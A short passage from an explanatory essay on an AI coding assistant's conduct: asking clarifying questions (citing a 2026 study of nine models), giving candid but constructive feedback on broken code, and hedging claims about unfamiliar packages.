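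If the purpose is unclear, the assistant can ask about it before it starts. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 100 tasks based on paid freelance jobs and had each model question a simulated client before writing any code. Models that understood the client's requirements better delivered more working software, with a correlation of 0.89. This does not prove that asking questions caused the success, because stronger models may be better at both understanding requirements and writing code.

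Bluntness may discourage people, especially beginners who have spent weeks on a project. An assistant can reduce this risk by crediting the parts that work and offering a next step, but it should not understate the fault. If a guard does nothing, saying it "could be more robust" wrongly implies that it partly works. Some people will still be disappointed, but they would be worse off finding out during a real incident.

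The strongest objection is that the assistant may be wrong. A package published last week will be missing from its training data, and a company's internal package will never appear on PyPI. The assistant should look the name up and report "not on PyPI today" rather than "does not exist". If it cannot look the name up, it should say that it does not recognise it and ask where the package comes from. The user can correct a mistake about the package in a minute, and the warnings about `stop_agent` and the guard's error handling would still apply.
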